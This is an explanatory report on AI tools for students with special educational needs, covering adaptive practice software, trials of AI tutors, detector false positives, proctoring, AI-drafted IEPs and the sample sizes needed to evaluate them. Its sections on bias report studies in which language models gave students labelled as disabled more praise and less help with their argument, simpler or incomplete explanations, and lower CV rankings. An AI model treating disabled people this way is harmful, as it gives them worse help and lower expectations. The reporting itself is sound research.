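Adaptive practice software can hold a student back even if he practises as much as everyone else. The software in the earlier example uses Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats a skill as either learned or not learned. After each answer, it multiplies the odds that the student has learned the skill by a fixed number. With that example's slip rate of 10% and guess rate of 20%, a right answer multiplies the odds by 4.5 (0.9 / 0.2). A wrong answer divides them by 8 (0.8 / 0.1), so it changes the odds more than a right one does.

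Daniel, an invented student, can turn fractions into decimals in his head, but a motor impairment makes him type slowly and hit the wrong keys. The program starts from an estimate of 50%.

| Fraction | What happens | Program's mark | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Daniel types 0.5 | Right | 82% |
| 3/4 | He works out 0.75 but types 0.57 | Wrong | 36% |
| 1/5 | He types 0.2 | Right | 72% |
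| 3/8 | He works out 0.375 but runs out of time | Wrong | 24% |

(The calculation leaves out the small allowance that many programs make for learning between questions.)

Daniel worked out all four answers correctly, but the program now estimates that he probably lacks the skill and gives him easier fractions. He mistypes some of those too, so he never reaches the percentages his class is studying. More practice may not help, because with these settings the estimate will tend to fall with practice if typing and time limits cause a student who knows a skill to get more than about 42% of answers wrong.

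The developer could let the program learn how often each student slips. With Daniel's slip rate set at 40%, the same four answers would raise its estimate from 50% to 69%. But the program would then take longer to detect that he had not learned a skill. It would be simpler to remove the time limit and let him correct an answer before the program marks it.

Students without disabilities can have the same problem. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that beginners' code rarely works the first time, often because of a syntax error rather than a misunderstanding. Bayesian knowledge tracing would have classed these students as never having mastered the topic, so Chung and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many serious attempts a student had needed, so that a typing mistake would count for less.

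This approach might suit Daniel, but the system also used the quality of a student's conversations with the tutor as a sign of progress. A student who finds typing hard may write very little, and the system could wrongly treat this as a lack of understanding. The paper does not report whether this happened to students with disabilities.

The error can also begin before the first exercise. *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups* describes a program that uses each student's autumn test scores to choose lessons. A geometry score of 176 to 188, for example, leads to third-grade geometry lessons. A student who took the test without her usual accommodations may start the year with lessons below her real level, although the program also lets students choose other material.

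Easier work can hold back even students who are already behind. *Learning Gains from Online Math Practice at Varying Difficulty Levels* analysed data from more than 37,000 students who used IXL, from kindergarten to eighth grade. Lower-achieving students benefited from practising below-grade content, but they benefited most from grade-level content. Teachers may have given grade-level work to the students they thought were ready for it, so the harder work may not have caused the larger gains. The finding is still a reason for teachers to check what level the software has chosen and to override it when a student can do more.

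### Why some studies find wider gaps and others narrower ones

In the trial in Sierra Leone, students who started ahead gained more from Gemini's Guided Learning feature. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate that a student with an average starting score gained 0.25 SD, one who started 1 SD higher gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started 1 SD lower gained about 0.06 SD. Google acknowledges that new educational tools often widen such gaps and says it wants to narrow them.

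The cause is unclear. Google suspects that weak reading is a barrier, but students' reading scores made no detectable difference to how much they gained. Students worked in pairs, so a poor reader may have had a partner who could read the replies. The effect also differed by grade. Eighth-grade classes with Gemini scored about 0.35 SD higher than those without, while seventh-grade classes with Gemini scored slightly lower. Both grades took the same mathematics test, so the seventh-graders presumably started with lower scores, and part of the difference between weak and strong students may be a difference between grades.

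*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) studied people learning to program with an unrestricted chatbot. In two laboratory experiments, access to the chatbot had no overall effect on learning, but it improved learning for those who already knew more and impaired it for those who knew less. Those who had the chatbot solve exercises covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. Much of this comes from exploratory analyses, so other researchers need to replicate it.

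In Taiwan, by contrast, Chung and colleagues found that a personalised order of exercises raised beginners' exam scores by 0.215 SD and made almost no difference to students with experience (0.008 SD). They suggest that their method may help to close gaps. This is plausible, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, as its standard error is about 0.14 SD, based on the p-values they report. The students had also volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and many were highly motivated and had well-educated parents, according to The Hechinger Report.

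These results conflict less than they seem to. Lehmann and colleagues let students decide how to use a chatbot, and it harmed those who knew less. In Chung's trial, all students had the same chatbot, and the software chose the next exercise for half of them. In the studies by Holstein and Gurung, an adult went to the students who were struggling. A reasonable hypothesis is that gaps widen when students have to direct their own learning and narrow when a teacher or the software initiates the support. The Sierra Leone trial only partly fits this hypothesis, because teachers planned and led the lessons.

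All these studies grouped students by their initial knowledge or scores, which are only a stand-in for SEN. A beginner in Python may learn very quickly. A student may have low scores because she missed months of school or has just moved to the country. A student with dyslexia may be among the best in the class at mathematics. In a study of three US states, students with speech or language disabilities scored close to the state average. The large AI trials that reported results by disability, including those of Khanmigo and NUMI, were too imprecise to show whether the tools widened the gap.

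### What students could lose if software replaces a specialist

The gap can also widen if a school gives a student software in place of a specialist's time. This can happen without a deliberate policy, for example if a specialist teacher takes on more students because half of them now spend the session on laptops. Something similar happened earlier with online courses. Education Next's *Online Courses Are Harming the Students Who Need the Most Help* quotes a warning that US high schools were steering struggling students into these courses, although those students most needed skilled teachers.

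*Special Education Substantially Improves Learning* (Coffey, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a study of three states, provides the best evidence of what students with special educational needs could lose. It follows students who first entered special education between fourth and eighth grade. Their scores had been falling by 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations (SD) a year, and within three years of entering they were 0.2 to 0.4 SD higher than if the decline had continued.

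If schools refer students after an unusually bad year, part of the first-year rise in scores could be regression to the mean. Coffey and colleagues dismiss such explanations too quickly, although regression to the mean is much less likely to explain why scores kept rising for several more years. The researchers also found gains of about the same size when they compared students who had just entered special education with others who would enter it later. In Massachusetts, one of the three states, the results hardly changed when they accounted for test accommodations, so the students did not score higher merely because someone read them the questions.

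The gains were similar for specific learning disabilities, speech and language disabilities, emotional disabilities and the category that includes ADHD. The study largely excludes students with severe disabilities. It also cannot show which part of special education works, or whether specialist teaching, smaller groups or regular checks on progress might matter most.

Average use of Khan Academy produces gains of 0.031 SD a year, which would come to about 0.09 SD over three years if they added up. A student who lost special education and got this instead would end up roughly 0.1 to 0.3 SD worse off. The estimates for special education and Khan Academy come from different students, and better software or more practice would reduce the loss, so these figures show only its likely scale. Coffey and colleagues also cite Ballis and Heath, who found that students in Texas completed less education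 when schools withdrew their special education services.

A direct test would give some students an AI tutor and others the same number of hours with a specialist teacher. None of the large trials of AI tutors made this comparison. The Khanmigo trial came close because the program replaced schools' usual remedial work, but in most schools that work already included practice software. Svensson and colleagues compared a technology with special education in Sweden and found no significant difference in reading. But their students used it to listen to texts and dictate in one-to-one sessions with an adult, so the study does not show what happens when software takes over the teaching.

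### Students who have no specialist to lose

Many students with SEN get no specialist help, and without an AI tutor they may get no extra support. Students in the three-state study had spent years in school before anyone placed them in special education, and they fell further behind each year. The average gain from Khan Academy is about as large as that yearly decline. Even if weaker students gain less than average, a cheap program might slow their decline while they wait for an assessment.

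Software can also extend human help to more students. Gurung and colleagues describe two randomised trials of intensive tutoring, each lasting a year. In one, students worked with a tutor throughout and gained 0.26 SD. In the other, they alternated between a tutor and a computer program and gained 0.23 SD, at 30% lower cost. The trials tested general tutoring, not special education, but they suggest that a specialist with too many students might share the work with software without much loss of learning. If a school used this arrangement only to save money, students who already see the specialist every day would be worse off.

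The case for using AI while students wait for an assessment is weaker if using it makes them wait longer. A school might count the program as support and put off the assessment, especially if the program's own reports show progress. To prevent this, the school can request the assessment on the day it gives the student the program, and judge progress by a test the student takes without the program's help.

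## Do AI systems judge students with disabilities unfairly?

Speech recognition can misjudge a student because of how she speaks, and adaptive software because of how she types. A language model can also treat her differently if told she has a disability. Tests on identical essays show that this label changes the feedback models write, but there appears to be no published test of whether it changes the grade. There is less evidence on cheating-detection software. One study of an outdated detector of AI-written text found a small difference for writers who were probably autistic, and the case against exam-monitoring software rests mainly on students' accounts and legal argument.

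### The same essay with a different label

A paired test shows whether a label affects a model's output. Researchers ask a model for feedback on an essay, then ask again about the same essay with one added fact, such as that the student has a learning disability. Any consistent difference between the replies must come from the label. Researchers need many essays because a language model usually words its reply differently each time, even when the prompt is the same.

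In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) ran this test on 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders. They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama) to comment on each essay as an English teacher would. When the request mentioned a learning disability, the models used words such as "great", "try", "easier" and "shorter" more often, and "reasoning", "analysis" and "argument" less often. A student identified as having a learning disability would therefore get more praise and less help with their argument.

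The 20 words most typical of the labelled feedback made up 6.6% of the words counted in that feedback, compared with 3.3% in the unlabelled feedback. Tan and colleagues chose these words because they were more common in the labelled feedback and then counted them in the same feedback, so some increase was inevitable. The words themselves are therefore better evidence than the size of the increase. A label for students still learning English instead led to more comments on grammar and spelling, so the models were not simply reacting to an extra sentence.

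No students read the feedback, so the study cannot show whether it made anyone's writing worse. All four models are also old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Simpler explanations, but not from every model

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to invented college students. They estimated each explanation's difficulty with readability formulas that give a US school grade. On problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations for American students averaged grade 11.3 for those described as "able-bodied" and 10.6 for those described as "disabled". Most of the models showed the same pattern, but GPT-OSS-20B gave disabled Indian students slightly harder explanations.

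This test was less controlled than Tan and colleagues', because the 100 profiles for each country also varied in income, college and other traits. An earlier study, *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024), also found that the direction of the bias can change. GPT-4o wrote simpler explanations for disabled students than for others, but picked harder ones for them when it had to choose among existing texts.

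An easier explanation is not necessarily a worse one, and readability formulas don't measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. Gupta and colleagues print two explanations of the same circuit problem. The one for a rich, able-bodied student at an elite college has a reading grade level of 18.7, and the one for a poor, rural, disabled student at a state college has a level of 8.4. The simpler explanation used so much of its length limit on basic concepts that it ended before giving the answer. The harder one reached the right answer but got the voltage across the capacitor wrong on the way, because it subtracted voltages that do not peak at the same time.

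### How models describe disabled people

Urbina, Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Disability Ethics and Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Gemini to describe people, patients and athletes, some with a disability and some with no disability status given. According to Amplitude's *Does ChatGPT Discriminate Against Amputees?*, the chatbots described the disabled people as having significantly fewer favourable qualities and more limitations. When the request gave no disability status, three of the 120 descriptions (2.5%) mentioned a disability, whereas about 15% of the population has one. This difference is weaker evidence of bias, because a short description of someone with dyslexia or epilepsy need not mention the condition.

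Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports similar results from a much larger test. Researchers at Special Olympics and Oregon State University had five AI models write roughly 25,000 stories set in everyday situations, such as going to a shop. In half of the stories, the main character had an intellectual disability. These characters tended to be younger, had more supervision and made fewer of their own decisions. The researchers used another AI model to analyse the stories, so that model's biases may have affected the results.

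Neither study involved schoolwork, but a model with the same tendency might propose that a sixteen-year-old learn to shop with an adult when she could learn to shop alone.

*AccessEval* (2025) compared AI models' answers to general questions with and without a mention of disability. On two automatic measures of tone, between 51% and 59% of the answers scored lower when the question mentioned a disability. If ties are rare, about 50% would score lower even if the models treated both versions alike. The excess over 50% is statistically significant but small.

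### Do models give disabled students lower grades?

Most tests that include disability examine how models teach, not how they mark. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the largest earlier study. The nearest evidence comes from job applications. Amplitude describes an experiment in which University of Washington researchers asked ChatGPT-4 to rank versions of one person's CV. Some versions kept everything in the original and added achievements connected with disability, such as a leadership award. ChatGPT-4 consistently ranked these below the original. Instructing it to avoid such prejudice reduced the effect but did not remove it.

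Marking an essay against fixed criteria leaves less room for prejudice than ranking job applicants, so the result may not carry over. But withholding a student's disability label may not be enough to prevent bias. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) used more than 25,000 student essays and found that GPT-4o could sometimes tell from the writing that English was not the student's first language. Its scoring errors for these students were larger when it guessed correctly. A student's spelling might reveal dyslexia in the same way, but the study did not examine disability.

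### When is different treatment proper support?

Treating every student identically can be unfair. Austria's school-leaving exams have special marking criteria for some disabilities, and *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automatic marking must take these criteria into account. A program with no information about a student's dyslexia might deduct marks for spelling mistakes that examiners are required to ignore.

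Suppose Maya writes that salt dissolves faster in hot water "because it is hot". A chatbot that knows about her dyslexia could reply, "Say what the water particles do." This is easy to read and holds her science to the same standard as anyone else's. It could also reply, "Great start! Try a shorter sentence." That is just as easy to read but doesn't tell Maya that her explanation is incomplete.

The label "learning disability" is often too vague to justify changing the feedback. It covers dyscalculia, for example, which is no reason to expect trouble with long sentences. Tan and colleagues asked the models to address the student's needs but gave them no information about those needs beyond the label, so any adjustment was a guess. A teacher could instead specify the help: "use short sentences in your comments, ignore spelling, and comment on the evidence as you would for anyone".

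Teachers can have this bias too. Tan and colleagues cite research that links the learning-disability label to lower expectations among teachers. A school deciding whether to use AI feedback therefore needs to know how it compares with the feedback its teachers already give.

### How an average hides false accusations

The false positive rate of an AI-text detector is the share of honest essays that it wrongly flags as written by AI. Suppose a school runs 1,000 honest essays through a detector:

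| Writers | Honest essays | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with SEN | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Other students | 850 | 17 | 2% |
| All students | 1,000 | 26 | 2.6% |

The supplier could truthfully advertise a false-accusation rate of 2.6%, even though students with SEN are three times as likely as their classmates to be falsely accused. They wrote 15% of the essays but received 35% of the false accusations.

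The risk also builds up over a year. If each student hands in ten essays and the errors are independent, 46% of honest students with SEN will face at least one false accusation, compared with 18% of honest students without SEN. The errors are probably not independent, because the detector reacts to writing style. Fewer students would then face an accusation, but some would face several.

### What researchers have measured about AI-text detectors

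In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a free detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The detector flags short texts more often, and the posts from autism forums were shorter, so they repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. It then flagged 1.7% of posts from autism forums and 1.2% of posts from general forums, a difference of five posts per thousand.

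The difference is statistically significant but is weak evidence about a student's risk today, because OpenAI built the detector to recognise GPT-2, a model far weaker than ChatGPT, and schools mostly use other detectors. Nobody verified who was autistic, and AI may have written a few of the posts. Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true difference is larger, because some people in each group belonged in the other. That is reasonable, since if a third of the posts in the autism forums came from people who were not autistic, a measured difference of 0.5 points would imply a true one of about 0.75. But the forums also discuss different topics, which could have created part of the difference.

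In the study, posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others, and their sentences varied in length just as much. These findings do not support the common explanation that such errors occur because autistic people write more predictably, as AI does.

The rest of the evidence is testimony. Chambers and Kelley cite a professor and a student, both autistic, who were falsely accused of using AI. They also cite two academics who tested detectors on their own writing and got far more false positives than the suppliers advertise. These accounts show that false accusations happen and can do harm, but not how much more often they happen to autistic students.

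Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering cannot solve the problem. The argument uses the total variation distance, which is 0 if a student's writing is statistically identical to AI output and 1 if the two never overlap. For any detector that sees only the text,

false positive rate ≥ detection rate − distance

Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI-written essays. If a student's writing has a distance of 0.4 from AI writing, the detector must wrongly flag at least 20% of her honest essays. For a classmate with a distance of 0.7, the formula gives a minimum of zero. A school usually doesn't know a given student's distance.

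The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that disabled students write more like AI than others do. It also applies only to judgements based on a single text, so a teacher can avoid the limit by looking at drafts and earlier work or by asking the student about the essay. Garland concludes that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct.

### Exam proctoring and early screening

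Proctoring software watches students through a webcam during an online exam and flags behaviour that might be cheating, such as looking away, moving about or speaking. A student with ADHD may look around the room, a student with Tourette syndrome may have tics, and a blind student's screen reader may sound like a second person. The software could plausibly flag all three, but the claim that it flags students with disabilities more often than other students rests mainly on disabled students' own accounts and on arguments from disability law, not on measured false positive rates. To measure these rates, researchers would have to record honest exams by students with and without disabilities and count the flags in each group. They should also count how many flags human reviewers uphold, since a flag that a teacher dismisses does less damage than a charge of cheating.

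Software that screens children for learning difficulties can also be unfair by missing children who need help. Developers usually train and test it on existing diagnoses, so it can repeat the mistakes in them. Chambers and Kelley cite an estimate that 80% of autistic women had no diagnosis at 18. A screener trained on such records could match them almost perfectly and still miss most autistic girls.

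Chambers and Kelley also describe two attempts to identify autistic people from their Twitter posts. Jaiswal and Washington first presented theirs as an aid to early diagnosis. They later published concerns that it could cause harm, acknowledged that the users had not explicitly consented, and deleted the models and the data. A school that screens pupils' written work without telling families would face the same objection about consent.

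### AI-drafted IEPs

In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit, 57% of licensed special education teachers in the United States said they used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in 2024–25, up from 39% a year earlier. (A 504 plan sets out accommodations for a disabled student under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act.) Education Week reports that the survey covered 806 teachers, of whom 275 taught special education, so the margin of error for the 57% figure is about six percentage points.

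The 57% covers several uses of AI, including spotting trends in a student's progress, summarising a plan and choosing accommodations, according to Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025). A teacher who once asked a chatbot to summarise a plan would count the same as one who let it draft every goal, so the figure does not mean that AI writes more than half of all IEPs.

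Teachers have good reason to want help drafting IEPs. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) cites an estimate of 6 to 10 hours for each plan, but the estimate comes from the description of a commercial IEP tool and may be high. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports on one district's experience. If the estimate is right, halving the time would save three to five hours per plan, although it matters whether teachers spend those hours with students or on a larger caseload.

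In the best test of quality, which was small, Rakap (2024) randomly assigned 22 novice special education teachers to write goals for autistic children with or without ChatGPT. The teachers who used ChatGPT took less time, and raters judged their goals to be better. Novices may have the most to gain, because over half of special educators in a study cited by Edutopia did not feel ready to write an IEP on their own when they finished training. Michigan Public (2026) reports that research at the University of Virginia and the University of Central Florida also found AI helpful to teachers who use it appropriately.

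Raters can see whether a goal such as "will read 90 words a minute by June" is specific and measurable, but only someone who knows the child can say whether she needs it. This is the core of the dispute over AI drafts. David Bateman raises this objection in the title of his post for the Council for Exceptional Children, *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child*. CDT warns that AI drafts may breach IDEA and may introduce errors and bias, according to K-12 Dive.

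How individualized a draft plan is depends largely on what the teacher enters. A model that receives only "ten years old, autism, reads below grade level" can only produce a generic plan. The system in *Automated IEP Generation* instead starts from a transcript of the parent–teacher interview, so it at least has details about the particular child. Plans written without AI can be generic too, since many teachers copy goals from ready-made lists.

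A school could test in an afternoon whether AI-drafted plans are individual. It could take the drafts for five students with the same diagnosis, remove the names and other obvious clues, and ask a teacher who knows the students to match each draft to its student. Guessing would get one right on average, so if the teacher does little better, the drafts are not individual. Running the same test on older plans written without AI would show whether the software has made plans less individual.

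Education Week reports that AI tools sometimes invent studies, so teachers also need to check any research a model cites to meet IDEA's evidence requirement.

### Privacy and monitoring

An IEP can contain diagnoses, test results and notes on behaviour, so a teacher who pastes one into a chatbot reveals far more than she would about most students. Education Week warns that entering this data into an unsecured program violates student privacy law. Removing the name helps, but in a small school the child's age, diagnosis and history together may still identify them.

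Many schools also use software that scans students' messages, searches and documents for signs of self-harm, violence or other trouble. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in hand*, a report on AI in schools, describes this monitoring as ubiquitous and its harms to students as persistent. Disabled students are likely more exposed to it. A student who needs a school laptop to read and write cannot switch to a paper notebook, and the software may record everything she says through a communication aid. These are reasons to expect more false alarms about disabled students, but they don't show that this happens. A district could check by comparing the share of false alerts for students with and without an IEP.

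### Why bias against disabled students is hard to measure

Almost all schools record students' age and sex, but disability is harder to classify. *AI Data-Driven Personalisation and Disability Inclusion* cites a review which found that researchers often wrongly treat disability as a single category. Gupta and colleagues did so when they labelled students only as "disabled", which could mean deafness, dyslexia or a missing leg. Opposite effects on students with different disabilities could then cancel out in the results, as they could with the special education designation in the Khanmigo trial.

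Splitting students by type of disability quickly leaves too few in each group to measure error rates reliably. Suppose an AI-writing detector wrongly flags 6% of the essays that autistic students write themselves. If 20 autistic students at a school each submit one such essay, there is a 29% chance that the detector will flag none of them, and the school might wrongly conclude that it does not misjudge autistic students.

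Many students also have a disability that nobody has identified, or that they prefer not to disclose, but this need not distort the comparison much. If the school in the table above knew about only half of its students with SEN, it would still measure an error rate of about 6% for those students, and 2.3% instead of 2% for everyone else. The rate for the known students could differ, however, because they might have more severe difficulties than the other students with SEN. The greater problem is that the school could not protect the students it did not know about.

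Often the data don't record which students have disabilities. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested AI marking on two university computer science exams and found that it could mark students who had made a genuine attempt far too harshly. The published data include no personal characteristics, which protects the students' privacy but makes it impossible to check whether disabled students were affected more.

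PERSUADE, the collection of essays that Tan and colleagues used, records whether each student has an identified disability and includes scores from human markers. Researchers could have a current model score those essays and compare its scores with the human ones, separately for students with and without disabilities. They could then add or remove the disability label and see whether the model's scores change.

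## What evaluation would show that a tool benefits these students?

To show that a tool benefits students with SEN, researchers have to establish that these students can use it, that they learn more with it than without it, and that the gain remains when the tool is taken away. If the tool's makers also claim that it narrows the attainment gap, or at least doesn't widen it, researchers have to compare the gains of students with and without SEN. That comparison needs by far the largest study. A trial of 1,000 students, 150 of them with SEN, can reliably detect a difference in gains between the two groups only if it is at least about 0.5 SD, which is more than the total effect of most educational programmes.

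| Question | Method that answers it | Common substitute that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Can students use the tool? | Watching students with different disabilities do real tasks with their own assistive technology | The supplier's accessibility report |
| Does it help them? | A randomised trial among students with SEN, or a single-case design | The average effect on all students |
| Does it help them as much as others? | An interaction test in a very large trial or several pooled ones | A separate significance test for each group |
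| Does the gain last? | An unaided test weeks or months later | Scores inside the program |

A failed WCAG audit or a high word error rate can rule a tool out before anyone recruits students, but good results on these checks cannot show that a student will manage a whole lesson with it. Testing with a handful of students can also miss faults. If a fault stops one in ten students with a given disability, a group of five testers with that disability has only a 41% chance of including anyone it affects, and a group of twenty has an 88% chance.

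### How many students does a trial need?

Suppose researchers assign 1,000 students by lottery, half to use a tool and half not, and 15% of the students in each half have SEN. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. With N students in two equal groups, the smallest effect they can detect, in SD, is

smallest detectable effect = 5.6 / √N

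The standard error of the effect is 2/√N. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes it 2.8 standard errors in total, or 5.6/√N.

For the difference between the effects on two groups, the formula also needs p, the share of students with SEN:

smallest detectable difference = 5.6 / √(N × p × (1 − p))

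| What the researchers want to detect | Students | Smallest detectable size (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| The effect on everyone | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| The effect on students with SEN | 150 | 0.46 |
| The difference between that effect and the effect on others | 150 and 850 | 0.50 |

The school trials of AI tutors described earlier found average gains of roughly 0.06 to 0.26 SD. A trial of 1,000 students would probably miss a gain of that size among students with SEN, and would almost certainly miss an even smaller difference between groups.

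Rearranging the formulas shows that researchers need (5.6 / 0.10)², or about 3,100, students to detect an overall effect of 0.10 SD. To detect a difference of 0.10 SD between the groups, they need that number divided by 0.15 × 0.85, or about 24,600 students, nearly eight times as many.

Adding students without SEN hardly helps detect a difference, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With 150 students with SEN and 10,000 without, the smallest detectable difference is still 0.46 SD.

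Differences in the effect between groups also tend to be smaller than the effect itself. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers two groups of equal size. The difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so estimating it with the same precision requires four times as many people. If the difference is also half as large as the overall effect, researchers need four times as many again, or 16 times in total. When only 15% of students belong to one group, the total rises to about 31 times.

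If scores from the start of the year account for 60% of the variation in final scores, adjusting for them cuts the required sample from 24,600 students to about 9,800. The reduction will be smaller if the starting test measured students with SEN poorly, for instance because some took it without their accommodations.

### Why "significant for one group, not for the other" proves nothing

If the tool in the 1,000-student trial raises everyone's scores by exactly 0.20 SD, researchers who test each group separately have an 83% chance of finding a significant effect among the 850 students without SEN, but only a 23% chance among the 150 with SEN. In about 64% of such trials, the tool would therefore appear to work only for students without SEN, although it helps both groups equally.

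The mistake can also make a product look better than it is. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.35 SD for students with SEN (p = 0.03) and 0.12 SD for the others (p = 0.08). A supplier could advertise the tool as working specifically for students with SEN. But the difference of 0.23 SD has a standard error of 0.18, so its p-value is about 0.19. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this kind of mistake as one reason so many studies appear to find that an effect differs between groups.

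An interaction test avoids the problem by testing the difference directly. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Subgroup analysis in multi level hierarchical cluster randomized trials*, build theirs on a model that, without its terms for schools and classes, amounts to this:

score = a + b × tool + c × SEN + d × tool × SEN

Here "tool" is 1 for students who have the tool and 0 for the rest, and "SEN" is 1 for students with SEN and 0 for the rest. The tool's effect is b for students without SEN and b + d for students with SEN, so the difference between the two effects, which is what matters here, is d. In the earlier example of a widening gap, students without SEN gain 10 points and students with SEN gain 6, so b is 10 and d is −4.

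A non-significant d doesn't show that the tool helps both groups equally, because small trials rarely produce significant results. Researchers who want to claim equal benefit should decide beforehand how large a shortfall they would tolerate, say 0.05 SD, and make the claim only if the whole 95% interval for d lies above −0.05. The Khanmigo trial would narrowly fail to meet that standard, because its interval extended down to about −0.055 SD per term.

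### Randomising whole classes

Schools can seldom give a tool to half a class, so researchers usually assign whole classes or schools. Students in one class share a teacher and tend to score alike, and each extra classmate therefore adds less information than a student from elsewhere. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, the "design effect", by which researchers multiply the number of students:

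design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In this formula, m is the class size, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 40 classes of 25 and an ICC of 0.15, the design effect is 4.6. The 1,000 students provide as much information about the overall effect as 217 students assigned individually, and the smallest effect the trial can detect rises from 0.18 to 0.38 SD.

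When researchers estimate the difference between students with and without SEN, the clustering penalty depends on how the students with SEN are distributed across classes. *Accounting for expected attrition in the planning of cluster randomized trials* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that takes this into account. If every class has the same share of students with SEN, researchers can compare classmates, the teacher's influence cancels out, and the smallest detectable difference stays at around 0.5 SD. If all the students with SEN are in separate classes, the full design effect applies and the smallest detectable difference is above 1 SD.

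Most schools lie between these extremes. The Nuffield Foundation's *The uneven distribution of pupils with SEND in mainstream schools* reports that in 2024/25, the quarter of English primary schools with the highest rates of EHC plans had about six times as many pupils with plans as the quarter with the lowest. Students with SEN in one class may also share a teaching assistant, whose skill raises or lowers all their scores together. The model that Chakraborty and colleagues use accounts for this effect. The stronger the effect, the more classes a trial needs.

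### Recruiting, pooling and registering

The most direct remedy is to recruit more students with SEN. If they make up half of a 1,000-student trial, the smallest detectable effect on them falls from 0.46 to 0.25 SD, and the smallest detectable difference between the effects on them and on their classmates falls from 0.50 to 0.35 SD. A trial that recruits only students with SEN needs about 780 participants to detect an effect of 0.20 SD. A well-funded team could run one, but it couldn't show whether their classmates would have gained more. Even a large trial can't show which disabilities the tool suits if it groups all these students together as "SEN".

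A recent English trial shows that such recruitment is possible and how it can go wrong. *Evaluation of the Whole School SEND Review programme* (Lewin, Morris and colleagues, 2025) tested a year of training and peer review, without AI, meant to improve schools' support for pupils with special educational needs and disabilities (SEND). The trial began with 4,178 pupils with SEND in 156 randomly assigned schools, and the main outcome was their English Language exam mark. The estimated effect was 0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.17.

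About 55% of those pupils were missing from the main analysis, so even this modest result is uncertain. Only 11 schools withdrew, according to the Education Endowment Foundation (2025), which funded the trial. The larger problem was that Lewin and colleagues had to ask schools for exam data, in some cases five years after the schools had joined and after a pandemic. The evaluators therefore planned a second analysis using the National Pupil Database, the government's record of pupils in England, with results due in summer 2026. Trials can avoid much of this loss by obtaining consent to use such records at the start.

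Researchers can also pool trials. Uwimpuhwe, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *IPD meta-analysis*, combined pupil-level data from trials funded by the same foundation to see whether programmes helped pupils with English as an additional language as much as other pupils. The difference in effect between the two groups was 0.007 SD across 51 literacy trials (interval −0.034 to 0.049) and 0.002 SD across 25 mathematics trials (interval −0.030 to 0.037). Both intervals rule out a difference of 0.10 SD, which almost no single trial could do.

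Trials could be pooled in the same way for students with SEN if they recorded which students have SEN and shared the data. Four trials as precise as the Khanmigo one would together cut the margin of error on the difference from about 0.057 to 0.028 SD. But a pooled average combines different programmes, so an average difference of zero across fifty of them could include one that helps students with SEN a great deal and another that leaves them behind. Pooling weak studies, as Park and colleagues did, also does not correct their flaws.

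If researchers test ten subgroups and the tool's effect is the same in all of them, they still have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A public analysis plan, registered before the results, shows which comparisons they meant to make. Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish exploratory subgroup analyses, which suggest ideas, from confirmatory ones, which test an idea and need a sample large enough to do so. Even if it is registered, an interaction test with 150 students with SEN will usually find nothing because the sample is too small.

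### Single-case designs

When a disability is too rare for a large trial, researchers can use a single-case design. In one version, they measure a few students repeatedly and have each one start using the tool on a different date.

Suppose four students with intellectual disabilities are learning to read common words with an AI reading tutor. Each week, a teacher asks them to read 20 words with the program off. The researchers draw lots to decide who starts in week 4, week 7, week 10 and week 13. These are the students' average scores over each three weeks, with the first period of tool use in bold:

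| Student | Weeks 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | **9** | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | **8** | 11 | 12 |
| Cara | 7 | 7 | 8 | **11** | 13 |
| Dan | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | **10** |

Ana's scores alone would prove little, since she might have improved anyway. But Dan had the same twelve weeks of ordinary lessons and the same weekly practice at the test, and he hardly changed until he started the program. All four students made their largest gains when they started it.

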